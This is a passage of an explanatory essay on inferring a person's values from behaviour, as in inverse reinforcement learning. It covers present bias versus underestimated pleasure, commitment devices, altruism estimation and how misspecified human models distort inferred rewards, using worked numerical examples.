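The dispute over the conjecture is therefore about how brains produce behaviour, and in particular whether the shortest account of that process separates what someone wants from their mistakes in pursuing it, as people would. Kokotajlo himself doubts that it does. He expects that account to have many components, and thinks people would argue about which of them to count as values.

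Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, show that describing a system's behaviour by its goals is sometimes shorter. They compare treating a system as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, with treating it as an agent, which pursues a goal and occasionally makes mistakes. A falling stone is better described as a device, because a wish to reach the ground wouldn't explain its parabolic path. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe by the goal of winning than by its weights.

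In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with balloons of four colours. Suppose it takes ten steps straight towards the red one, facing an empty cell each time. Their formulas give these steps a probability of about 1/44 if the triangle is an agent and 1/286 if it is a device. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the triangle is an agent is now about 87 percent. But they consider only agents that are close to rational. If they had included agents that hate a balloon and usually choose what they like least, a triangle that hates red would have explained the ten steps exactly as well as one that likes red.

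That ambiguity of sign would remain even if Kokotajlo were right about everything else. He asked whether it would also count against Occam's razor in other fields, since anyone can add two cancelling minus signs to a physical theory. This is harmless in physics, because both versions make the same predictions and nobody needs to know which is true. But someone who wants to help the man needs to know which account of his values is true.

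Proposition 8 and a reasonable language are enough to show that behaviour and simplicity don't determine values. How much the observer has to add depends on whether the conjecture is true. If it is false, he may need little more than the assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they value, which excludes the reversed pairs. If it is true, excluding the pairs in the table won't be enough. Armstrong told Kokotajlo that two bits of information would rule out the three degenerate pairs, but that others almost as bad would replace them.

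### Other measures of simplicity, and other evidence

Kokotajlo suggested that a measure that also counts running time might suit a finite mind better than program length alone. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered such measures in an appendix. The indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy, so it remains near the minimum. The greedy planner is slower because it has to run the policy again for each available action to find which one earns the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting the planner read the reward function's program, find the policy inside it and run that once.

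Limiting the complexity of only one half of the pair doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible rewards and the greedy pair has one of the simplest planners. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex doesn't help because an observer could meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest. None of this shows whether the sensible pair is the simplest by the new measure, so Kokotajlo's objection applies to that measure too.

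The LessWrong user Veedrac objects that Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns mathematical functions, not people, so it doesn't show that a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes is as complex as one who "nega-competently" pursues bad ones. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong replies that a person's preferences are an interpretation, not a fact about the person. He says people find one interpretation natural because evolution gave them similar ways of understanding each other, just as "Thor is angry" once seemed a simpler explanation of lightning than electromagnetism. Veedrac compares preferences to temperature, arguing that a scale can run upwards or downwards but some things are still hotter than others, and that there are likewise facts about which states of mind people like.

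If Veedrac is right, those facts could show which sign is correct. But the observer would have to learn them from something other than the policy, such as how the brain works, so the objection doesn't refute the propositions. The man's own testimony doesn't count as such outside evidence, because it is part of his behaviour. A decomposition has to explain both his instruction at noon to ignore his later pleas and his announcement at midnight that he has changed his mind, along with everything else he does.

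*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal, adds an explicit assumption that people are competent. It favours simple reward functions under which a random policy would rarely do as well as the person does. This counts heavily against the reversed pair, because a competent person would do worse under reversed rewards than almost any random policy. The greedy pair, however, scores as fully competent because it rewards the man for whatever he does, so only the complexity of its rewards counts against it. Whether the observer rejects the greedy pair therefore depends on how the observer weighs simplicity against competence. The proposal also acknowledges that people may not be very competent by the values they would endorse.

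### What commitment adds

Armstrong and Mindermann's results apply to all behaviour, including a man buying an apple and eating it. The plausible decompositions of his behaviour into values and rationality all imply that he likes apples, although the behaviour also fits the implausible theory that he hates them and always does what he likes least. When an agent binds itself, however, plausible decompositions can imply different values.

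Suppose the man's enjoyment of the extra drinks is worth 8 rather than 4, and he still misses the money by 6. He has no present bias, but until he is in the bar he counts only half of the pleasure, like the wedding guest who may not have foreseen how good the party would be. At noon he thinks having the card would be worth 4 − 6 = −2, and since he knows from experience that he will ask for it, he gives it away. At midnight it is worth 8 − 6 = 2 to him, and he asks for it. If these are his rewards, the friend should return the card, but if he is present-biased, the friend should refuse.

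The match doesn't depend on these numbers. Let u be the immediate pleasure of an act and c its later cost, both as the present-biased man values them. He values the act at β(u − c) in advance and at u − βc at the moment of choice. Suppose the unimaginative man gets a pleasure of u/β from the act at the same cost c, but counts only a fraction β of that pleasure in advance.

| | Present-biased man | Unimaginative man |
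| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged in advance | β(u − c) | u − c |
| Judged on the spot | u − βc | (u − βc)/β |
| Judged without the bias | u − c | u/β − c |

In each of the first two rows, one expression is a positive multiple of the other, so the two men always make the same choices about such acts. In the last row, the two expressions differ in sign exactly when u is less than c but more than βc, which is when the man rejects the act in advance but wants it on the spot. So the two decompositions disagree about what is good for him if and only if he reverses himself, which is also when he has a reason to bind himself.

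Each explanation involves a common human failing and ordinary tastes, and the two are about equally long, so Occam's razor gives little reason to choose between them. Assuming that the man does better than chance doesn't help either, because he does under both explanations.

Other kinds of commitment raise the same problem, because each can belong either to what the agent values or to how it chooses.

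| What the agent does | If the commitment is part of the rewards | If the commitment is part of the planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ex-smoker leaves the cigarettes in her coat | She would rather not smoke | She would like to smoke, but keeps to her rule |
| The woman on the tram buys a ticket | She values paying her way | She values the money more, but follows the principle |
| The father would turn the car around | He would rather go home than let the children fight | He would hate to go home, but carries out his threats |

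Knowing the whole policy settles some questions from earlier sections. The observer would know, for instance, that the reluctant bus company will share its route once its promise expires, and that the father means his threat. He still wouldn't know whether going home would be a relief or a sacrifice for the father.

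## Adding assumptions and evidence that favour one explanation

Most people who heard about the father and his car would guess that he dreaded going home. People often agree on such judgements, even though neither behaviour nor simplicity is enough to settle them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share premises about what others value and how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone cannot supply them. An observer who wants to choose between decompositions has to make at least one, and should know what it rules out and how to find out if it is wrong.

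### Assuming that people are nearly rational

A natural start is to assume that people do roughly what is best by their own values. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this assumption into a weight. They first estimate an agent's policy from its behaviour, then multiply the prior probability of each reward function by

exp(−cΔ)

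where Δ measures how far the policy falls short of the best one under those rewards, and c sets how strictly the observer expects rationality. Reversed rewards usually imply a large shortfall, so they lose most of their weight.

Unfortunately, the present-bias explanation loses weight too. Suppose the friend returns the man's card whenever he asks, and that the extra drinks are worth 4 and the lost money −6. Asking for the card then leaves him 2 worse off than not asking. With c equal to 2, the present-bias explanation gets a weight of e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. The explanation that he enjoys parting with the card at noon and enjoys having it back at midnight has no such shortfall, so its weight is 1. The observer will end up preferring this second explanation unless he already thought it at least 55 times less likely than present bias.

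Allowing for noise doesn't help. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can fit any record of choices by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes it. For a man who asks for his card on 73 percent of nights, the reward is −0.31 for asking and −1.31 for not asking. The difference of 1 would lead a noisily rational man with σ equal to 1 to ask on 73 percent of nights.

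The observer therefore has to limit what can be rewarding as well as how irrational people can be. He could assume, for instance, that nobody enjoys handing over a bank card for its own sake. Or he could fix the value of one action, as economists do. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction in instalments, in which the researchers assumed that quitting a series is worth 0.

A commitment can make such an assumption wrong. Suppose a reader has promised herself to finish a series. Quitting before the last instalment would be worth −2 to her, and reading it is worth −1. She will probably read it, and an observer who assumes quitting is worth 0 will conclude that the instalment is worth 1 to her. His model fits her reading perfectly. If she gave up the promise, she would start skipping instalments that he thinks she enjoys, and he would discover the mistake.

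A more ambitious approach would derive people's mistakes from the limits of their brains. Someone who can make only a few computations may do best by following rough rules that look like biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention this as a possible source of assumptions about planners, but think it extremely difficult in practice. The approach also assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for, but couples who use contraception show that the two differ.

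### Learning the planner where the rewards are known

An observer can instead learn how someone chooses from tasks where it is already known what that person wants. Suppose the man takes $10 today over $19 tomorrow, but prefers $21 tomorrow to $10 today, and always waits for the larger sum when both payments are at least a week away. If each dollar is worth the same to him, his β lies between 10/21 and 10/19, or close to 0.5. If losing the money costs him 6, handing over the card at noon shows that the drinks are worth less than 6 to him. Asking for it back at midnight shows that they are worth more than about 3, since he then counts only half the cost. The friend should therefore refuse to return the card, because the drinks are worth less to the man than the money he would lose.

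This inference assumes that the man treats drinks as he treats money. A planner could behave in any way with reward functions that the observer hasn't tested. The man may also have taken the $10 because he doubted that the experimenter would pay the next day. The observer can hold back some of the man's tasks with known rewards and check whether the learned planner predicts his choices in them. Tasks with snacks or tiring work would be a better test than more choices about money. If the predictions fail there, the observer has no reason to trust them at the bar, but success would only make the transfer more plausible.

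Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn planners in this way. They trained a neural network to reproduce how simulated agents with various biases turned rewards into actions. One version used known rewards for some of the tasks. Another started from a nearly rational planner and adjusted the planner and the rewards together until they fitted the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann called the project a promising first try. A learned planner could lead to better estimates of the rewards than a wrong assumption did, but the network planned so imprecisely that the estimates lost more accuracy than they gained from learning the planner.

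If we know an agent's rewards, we can also infer its beliefs from its choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assume that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. From where the players serve, the researchers infer how the players think each serve direction affects their chances of winning. The assumption is reasonable in a tournament, but a mother playing against her small son may be trying to lose. Researchers who applied the same method to her serves would infer that she had absurd beliefs about where to aim.

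### Observing the agent in several environments

If the observer knows that an agent is noisily rational, two environments are typically enough to identify its rewards, as the last section mentioned. To see why, suppose that two reward functions both fit the agent in one environment, so that they differ there by some potential Φ. If they also fit in a second environment, they differ there by some potential Ψ. The difference between them is the same in both places, so for every state and action

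Φ(s) − δE₁[Φ(s′)] = Ψ(s) − δE₂[Ψ(s′)]

where E₁ and E₂ average over the next states in the two environments.

For the woman with the cottage, whose discount factor is 0.5, we can compare ordinary weeks with weeks when a flood sends anyone who sets out back to town. The equation gives Φ(town) = Ψ(town) for staying in town and Φ(town) − 0.5Φ(cottage) = 0.5Ψ(town) for setting out. Together these imply Φ(cottage) = Φ(town), so the two reward functions can differ only by a constant. According to Rawat and Rust, this holds generally when the two environments have sufficiently different transition probabilities.

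Rewards that the observer has separated from one environment are also more useful in another. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy learned by imitation failed completely, but a robot trained on separately inferred rewards learned a new way to crawl. Observing the woman in a third environment is therefore a good way to check the inference. If the train to the cottage stops running, for example, and she doesn't act as her inferred rewards predict, either the rewards or the planner must be wrong.

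This check fails with an arbitrary planner. Each new environment gives the observer more equations about the same rewards, but it also adds unknowns, because the planner may turn those rewards into any behaviour in that environment.

More environments do help once the observer has narrowed the planners down to a few. The present-biased man and the unimaginative man from the last section make the same choices about acts that bring pleasure first and unpleasant consequences later, but an exercise class reverses the order. If the effort is worth −3 at the time, the benefit is worth 4 the next day, and β is 0.5, the two men value the class as follows.

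| | If he must decide at noon | If he decides at the door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present-biased man | 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1 |
| Unimaginative man | 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1 | 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1 |

The unimaginative man makes the same judgement at noon and at the door, whatever the effort and the benefit, because the pleasure still lies ahead both times. If the man would sign up at noon but refuse at the door, this account is wrong. Someone could rescue it by supposing that he also underestimates future effort. But then he presumably underestimates the future loss of money too, which gives him the same bias and the same values as the present-biased man.

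### Telling altruism from private tastes

Other people can serve as different environments. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that an agent in a group of n cares about its own private reward plus a share of everyone else's:

Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ/(n − 1)) × (sum of the others' private rewards)

The number λ measures the agent's altruism. It is 0 for a selfish agent, 1 for an agent that values the others' welfare as much as its own, and −1 for an agent that values harm to the others as much as its own welfare.

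Suppose Anna shares an office with one window seat and usually leaves it to her colleague Ben. From how often she does so, an observer infers that taking the seat is worth 1 less to her than leaving it. She may dislike the seat, or she may like it but want Ben to have it. If the seat is worth 4 to Ben, the observer knows only that r − 4λ = −1, where r is how much Anna values the seat itself and λ is the weight she gives to a colleague's benefit. When she shares with Carl, for whom the seat is worth only 1, she usually takes it, and the observer infers that r − λ = 0.5. Subtracting one equation from the other gives λ = 0.5 and therefore r = 1, so Anna likes the seat but wants Ben to have it.

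The observer also has to find out what the seat is worth to Ben and Carl, so Villin and Dimitrakakis require that the observer see every agent in at least two groups. They prove that if the groups differ enough in how the environment responds to each agent, the observer can determine every λ exactly and every private reward up to a constant. In the best case, this takes three different groups, drawn from a pool with one more agent than a group needs.

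In tests on randomly generated three-player games, their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 when it saw several groups and 0.352 when it saw only one, where 1 is the error expected from guessing. They also simulated a kitchen in which two of three slightly spiteful cooks worked each shift. From these cooks' behaviour, they could build an artificial partner with almost any chosen degree of altruism. A rival method that had seen only one pair produced partners that sometimes left a cook worse off when they were supposed to be more altruistic. But the simulated players all behaved as the model assumes, so these tests don't show how well the method would work on people.

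The model assumes that agents know each other's private rewards and care equally about everyone. The estimates for Anna predict that she will take the seat half the time when she shares with Dora, for whom it is worth 2. If she nearly always takes it, she may have been fond of Ben.

Principled commitment is harder to detect. If Anna leaves the seat to whoever has worked there longest, she may turn it down just as often with Carl as with Ben. The observer then finds that r − 4λ and r − λ are both −1, and concludes that she is selfish and dislikes windows.

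### Watching the agent learn

So far the agent's policy has stayed the same, but people who try something new often choose badly at first. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before finding that he likes thrillers most. The observer sees what he watches but not how much he enjoys it.

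The first case is a no-regret learner. Its total loss, compared with choosing the best action from the start, grows more slowly than the number of choices, so its average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can do nearly as well by assuming each time that the learner's most recent choice is the only rewarding one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner has lost at most 15 in 100 choices, someone who acts on the observer's guesses loses at most 16.

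But the observer can't learn how such an agent ranks the other options. An agent that always picks the first of two films has no regret if the films are worth 1 and 0, and none if both are worth ½. These two reward functions are about 0.71 apart, so however long the observer watches and whatever he guesses, his average error is at least 0.35 under one of them.

The observer can learn more from an agent that keeps making noisy choices while its estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. If someone settles into watching thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and westerns 10 percent, and σ is 1, then thrillers are worth ln 2, or about 0.7, more to them than comedies, and comedies are worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more than westerns. The agent's early mistakes matter less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero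 if the agent's own does and no option is too rare. They leave open how fast any method can match the agent's whole pattern of choice probabilities. They also note that people never know their own rewards as precisely as the model requires in the long run.

Learning can help distinguish the two accounts of the man at the bar. If he underestimates how much he will enjoy the evening, a few good evenings may correct him, and he should gradually stop giving his card away. A present-biased man who foresees his own behaviour has no false expectation to correct, so he should keep giving it away. A naïve woman who keeps joining gyms may instead start to restrict herself as she discovers that her plans fail. These tests assume that experience corrects false expectations but doesn't change present bias. They also require the agent to have the relevant experience. A man whose friend always refuses to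 return the card never finds out what the rest of the evening would have been like.

### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a poker player shows what an observer might gain from knowing the algorithm that produces the behaviour. Two possible algorithms lead to the same move from opposite motives. In a version with numbers, Alice can fold or pay 10 to see Bob's hand. If she folds, Bob gets the pot of 30. If q is the chance that Bob has the better hand, paying is worth this much more to her than folding:

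30(1 − q) − 10q = 30 − 40q

Two possible Alices would both pay. One wants the money and thinks Bob is bluffing. She puts q at 0.1, so she expects to gain 26 by paying. The other wants Bob to have the money and thinks his hand is strong. She puts q at 0.9, so she expects to lose 6 to him by paying.

If the observer could read Alice's estimate of q, he would know which Alice he was watching. But he would find only an unlabelled quantity in her brain or program that stands at 0.9 when she pays, and it could be either the chance that Bob has the better hand or the chance that he is bluffing. The observer might compare it with Bob's cards over many hands. If it tends to be high when Bob's cards are good, it looks like an estimate of his strength. However, an Alice who mistakes confidence for bluffing would produce the same pattern, and for her a high number would mean that she expected to win.

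To decide, the observer has to assume that her beliefs about Bob's cards are better than chance. He could test this by letting her see the cards, since the quantity should then change with what she sees. This assumption is easier to check than one about what she wants, because it concerns only what she knows. He would still need other evidence of which outcomes she likes to tell whether her algorithm maximises reward or minimises cost.

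The same goes for the ex-smoker. A scan might show that seeing the packet in her coat causes the same brain activity in her as in smokers. That would suggest she still wants a cigarette only if the activity reflects wanting and not, say, recognition or alarm.

### Asking the agent

The observer could also ask the man, on the morning after a late night, whether he regrets staying, but he should treat the answer as evidence that may be wrong. Suppose he expects a present-biased man to say yes eight times in ten, and an unimaginative man to say yes four times in ten, because almost anyone with a hangover has some regrets. If he initially thought the two accounts equally likely, a yes raises the probability of present bias to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds. Ten identical answers on ten mornings would be much weaker evidence than ten independent answers, because the man may just be repeating himself.

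The figures of eight in ten and four in ten are assumptions too. The observer could estimate them from people whose motives he has established in some other way, but he will rarely have such clear cases for values. He also has to assume that people are more likely to say what is true of them than the opposite, because otherwise a reversed account can explain every interview.

Commitments give people reasons to answer misleadingly. A father who has threatened to take his children home needs them to believe him, so he will insist in front of them that he would happily go. The observer should ask him when they can't hear, and choose a question that separates wanting to go home from being willing to go only because of the threat. For example, the observer could ask whether he would be pleased if the beach turned out to be closed and they had to go home anyway. If he says he would be disappointed,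 he doesn't want to go home but is prepared to do it for the sake of his threat.

The order of the questions can affect which values people report, so the observer should vary the order and give little weight to answers that change with it. If the man says one thing at noon and another at midnight, the observer can't treat the difference as noise in the same way, and must decide whose standpoint counts before using either answer.

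### Predicting a choice without settling the explanation

Sometimes the observer only needs to predict the agent's next choice. He can rule out an option if every explanation that fits the record rules it out. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives exact conditions for doing this when the agent chooses what it expects to work best and was right about the effects of its actions in the setting where the observer watched it.

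Say the man chooses each evening between the bar and the cinema, and the observer has a score between 0 and 1 for how well each evening turned out. On a share p of the evenings the man has his card, and on those evenings the cinema scores higher than the bar by g on average. On the rest his friend has it. Now the friend moves away, so he will always have the card. The observer knows how the evenings with the card went. But the man may have given it away on evenings that were different in some way, and if he had kept it then, the bar might have scored 1 and the cinema 0. So the observer can rule out the bar only if

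pg − (1 − p) > 0

If p is 0.9 and g is 0.2, the left side is 0.08, and the man will choose the cinema. If he had his card on half the evenings or fewer, the observer can't rule out the bar, no matter how much better the cinema was. If the friend always held the card, the record is consistent with either choice.

In the original example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. The patients' blood pressure used to vary, but a second drug will now hold it constant. The record implies only that the system's preference is at least −0.4 for the first treatment and at least −0.8 for the second, on a scale that starts at −1, so it might choose either. Observing the system in more settings would narrow these ranges.

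The ranges widen if the system's real aim differs from the measured one. If at least 90 percent of the measured successes are also successes under its real aim, the limits fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing connects the two aims, both limits fall to −1, and the record rules out nothing. The same happens if the agent learns that something has changed, but the observer doesn't know how the agent thinks it has changed.

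### One man before, during and after his arrangement

An observer can combine these methods if he follows the man with the card for long enough. For the first hundred evenings, the man keeps his card and stays late on 73 of them. For the next hundred, he gives the card to his friend every noon. He asks for it back on 73 evenings, but the friend always refuses, so the man goes home early on all hundred. Then the friend moves away, and the man stays late on 73 of the next hundred evenings.

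The man would look thrifty if the observer saw only his spending in the middle period. The other two periods make it very likely that the arrangement kept him from staying late. During the arrangement, he also asked for the card as often as he had stayed late before, so his wish to stay late doesn't seem to have faded. If he had stayed late on only 20 evenings after the arrangement ended, the observer would have had to consider whether his tastes had changed or he had adopted a rule of his own.

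The three periods don't explain why he gave the card away. He may be present-biased or unimaginative, since with the right amount of noise either kind of man would ask for the card on 73 percent of evenings. He may also have given it away to please his friend, who liked to be useful. The observer can test this possibility by offering the man a locker with a timer. If he uses the locker as readily as he used the friend, he probably didn't give the card away to please the friend.

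To separate the other two accounts, the observer offers the exercise class on 40 days. The man must decide at noon on 20 of them, and he says yes on 12. He decides at the door on the other 20, and says yes on 5. If the class has the effort and benefit given earlier and σ is 1, a present-biased man would say yes about 62 percent of the time at noon and 27 percent at the door. An unimaginative man would say yes equally often at both times. Even at the rate that best fits an unimaginative man, the answers are about 12 times as likely to come from a present-biased one. If the observer thought the two accounts equally likely before, the probability of present bias is now about 93 percent.

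The observer should still keep watching, because the man may learn. Suppose that over the following year the man uses the locker less and less, and says each morning that he is glad he stayed. Perhaps he had underestimated these evenings, and the class misled the observer because the man dislikes deciding at the door. Or he may be drinking more out of habit, and his mornings no longer bother him because he has forgotten what they were like when he went home early. To find out which, the observer could ask him to go home early for a few weeks, and then ask the same question again.

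## Estimating the harm from a wrong model of the agent

The observer in the last section became 93 percent sure that the man with the bank card was present-biased. But the observer had compared only two models of the man, and both may be false, because no behavioural model describes a person exactly. Anyone who wants to act on inferred values needs to know how wrong those values could be if the model is wrong, and which actions would still be safe.

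### Mistakes that do no harm

Suppose an agent's planner g turns her true rewards R into a policy, and an observer assumes a different planner, f. With enough data, he settles on some reward function R′ that would produce the same policy if he were right:

f(R′) = g(R)

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which mistakes about the planner leave the inferred reward R′ as good as the true reward R, whatever R is. Under a lenient standard, R′ only has to make the same policies best as R does. A stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order as R, which matters if the best policy turns out to be unavailable.

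| Planner the observer assumes | Mistakes that leave the best policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always optimal | None | None, and the ranking is uncertain even without a mistake |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong amount of noise |
| Rewarded for varying its actions | A wrong weight on variety, and others with no simple description | A wrong weight on variety |

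Assuming the wrong amount of noise in the Boltzmann model multiplies every inferred reward by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. An observer of the man at the bar would go wrong only if he compared the man's inferred rewards with something measured separately, such as what the evening was worth to the friend.

The lenient standard allows for much stranger people. Its one substantial condition is that the agent takes the best action most often, and commitments often break it. On the present-bias account, the man asks for his card on most nights even though he would be better off without it. If rewards stand for a person's own welfare, the woman on the tram breaks the condition every time she buys a ticket.

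A binding commitment can also mislead the observer about which options the agent had. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan showing that such mistakes can sometimes be catastrophic.

### How a small error about patience grows

None of the planners in the table is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In the 2022 paper, this result depended on requiring the best policies to be exactly the same. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not always give nearly correct results, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would.

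Suppose a woman can put 91 into a locked savings account and take out 100 a year later. Her discount factor is 0.92 a year, and she finds the lock a slight nuisance, worth −0.5 to her. Using the account is therefore worth −91 + 0.92 × 100 − 0.5 = 0.5 to her, and with σ equal to 1 she uses it 62 percent of the time. An observer who thinks her discount factor is 0.90 calculates that the money alone is worth −91 + 90 = −1 to her. To explain how often she uses the account, he has to infer that the lock is worth 1.5 to her, so he wrongly concludes that she likes having her money locked away.

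His error about the lock is his error in the discount factor multiplied by the sum she gets back, 0.02 × 100 = 2. If he had been wrong about the discount factor by only 0.002, his error about the lock would still be 2 for a sum of 1,000. So any error in the discount factor, however small, can be harmful if the rewards are large enough.

To state this generally, Skalse and Abate need a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. They first remove the differences that never affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, and scale both functions to the same size. Without the scaling, doubling every reward would count as a difference even though the ranking stays the same, and two functions with tiny rewards could look almost equal even though they rank policies in opposite orders. The resulting distance is 0 if the rankings agree and 1 if they are opposite. Most pairs of reward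 functions are about 0.5 apart. If the distance is small, someone who acts on one function loses little by the standard of the other.

They prove that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, and actions make any difference to what happens next, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities. In their example, an agent on a slippery grid tries to go right, and is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for trying to go right on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where the agent always moves straight, the first gives 1 and the second gives −1. An observer who doesn't realise that the grid is slippery can't tell which of them he should have inferred.

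A third result is that a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. If a woman is almost indifferent between tea and coffee, she may choose tea 50.5 percent of the time when she slightly prefers it and 49.5 percent when she slightly prefers coffee. These policies are nearly the same, but the rankings are opposite. The distance gives her preference the same weight as any other, but serving her the wrong drink would hardly bother her. The woman with the savings account has more to lose, since an adviser who thinks she likes locks may tie up money she needs.

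These are worst cases, so a single misleading reward function is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer might avoid the problem by ruling out some reward functions in advance. For instance, if he knew that nobody values a lock for its own sake, he could tell from the savings account that the discount factor he had assumed was wrong. But some people do value locks for their own sake, so he would risk ruling out the true reward function.

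### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also begin with a worst case. Suppose a heating dial turns smoothly from 0 to 1. Someone who likes a cool room usually sets it low, but has an irrational fondness for a tiny range of settings at the top. An observer who sees only the top setting will conclude that she likes the heat. Because the range can be arbitrarily narrow, her overall behaviour can be arbitrarily close to what his model predicts.

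They prove that such a person exists for any set of observations and any assumed model, as long as actions vary continuously. But her quirk has to lie exactly where the observer happens to look, which they think is unlikely in practice.

Their positive result needs an assumption about how behaviour depends on the rewards. Let θ be the unknown number that the observer wants to infer. The logarithm of the probability of each action must be a curve that bends downwards everywhere as θ increases, by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

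(2/c) × D

where D measures how badly the model predicts the agent. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of what she does and the probability that the model gives it.

Suppose θ is how much more the man values an evening with his card than one without. His companions egg him on, so he asks for it as often as he would if θ were 0.5 higher. If the true θ is 0.5, he asks on 73 percent of nights, but a Boltzmann model with σ equal to 1 predicts 62 percent, so D is about 0.026. If the observer knows that θ lies between −2 and 1.5, c is about 0.105, and the bound on the squared error is 0.5. The observer infers that θ is 1, so the actual squared error is 0.25. A better model of the companions would reduce both D and the bound.

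The bound can also be too loose to help. Hong and colleagues show that if the observer has the wrong discount factor, D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

where γ and γ′ are the true and assumed factors. With two actions and rewards of at most 1, factors of 0.50 and 0.52 limit D to 0.33. Factors of 0.90 and 0.92 limit it only to 10, although the observer is wrong by the same 0.02.

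People who plan around their own weaknesses may not satisfy the assumption, which requires that once an action has become less likely as θ rises, it doesn't become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which going up is best for low and high values of θ but not for those in between. The sophisticated woman with a project, from Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, is another example. She starts for a prize of 19 but not for one of 21. She also starts for a prize of 23, because it is large enough to make even finishing late worthwhile. An observer who sees her start can't tell whether the prize is worth 19 or 23 to her.

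Hong and colleagues tested their result on simulated agents that crossed a grid to reach a goal. The agents could stop early at a waypoint worth 1 and had a 30 percent chance of moving in an unintended direction. Some agents underestimated that chance, and others were too short-sighted. An observer who assumed neither bias had to infer the value of the goal, which was 3, from the agents' behaviour. In three layouts, models that predicted the agents well also gave good estimates of this value.

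The researchers then asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-perfect play would therefore misjudge where they were trying to land. As the researchers made their model of the player more like the real players, its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the estimate.

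This is encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number, and everyone knew that the players wanted to land on the pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data single out one value of θ, and treat whether they do as a separate question. Skalse and Abate object to that assumption and to the condition on the curves, which Hong and colleagues leave largely unexamined. The two sets of results are compatible. A better model can improve the estimate of an observer who already knows roughly what someone is after, but it guarantees little if he has to consider every possible reward function. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

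### What an irrational agent can reveal

A correct model of someone's irrationality can prevent errors, and it can also let an observer learn more from her choices than he would if she were rational. Suppose he knows that the woman choosing between salad and a burger at noon and at seven gets a pleasure of 3 from the salad and no after-effects. Let p be her pleasure from the burger and c how much she suffers for it the next day. If she had no present bias and chose the salad both times, he would learn only that p − c is less than 3, and she might not like burgers at all. If he knows that her β is 0.5 and sees her choose the salad at noon but switch to the burger at seven, he also learns that p − 0.5c is more than 3. Together these imply that she enjoys the burger more than the salad and suffers for it the next day.

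If he instead treats her as noisily rational, he will see her choose each dish half the time and conclude that she values them equally.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated both effects. They used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which gave 64 possible reward functions. They gave the simulated agents various biases, such as optimism, short-sightedness, loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting. An observer who knew the bias then updated its beliefs after 3, 15 or 30 steps. For every kind of bias except loss aversion, the biased agent revealed more about its rewards than a rational one did at some degree of the bias.

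A driving simulation shows why. A driver has to merge into a lane of traffic, and the observer considers four possible sets of preferences that differ in how much the driver cares about speed.

| How many steps ahead the driver plans | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the other cars whatever she wants, so the observer learns nothing about her values from that choice. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake by leaving the road if she cares enough about speed, and merges if she cares less.

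The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased agents as noisily rational, he often did worse than if he had ignored their behaviour and kept his initial beliefs. In one case, a short-sighted agent took the nearer of two rewards because it didn't plan far enough ahead to notice the other. The observer took this as evidence that the farther reward was not much better. He usually did better if he assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong degree, or even confused two kinds of short-sightedness. But Chan and colleagues chose the biases themselves, so they knew which kind was right. Someone watching the man at the bar doesn't know whether he is present-biased or unimaginative, and getting the kind of bias wrong would do the most damage.

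### Allowing for every reward that still fits

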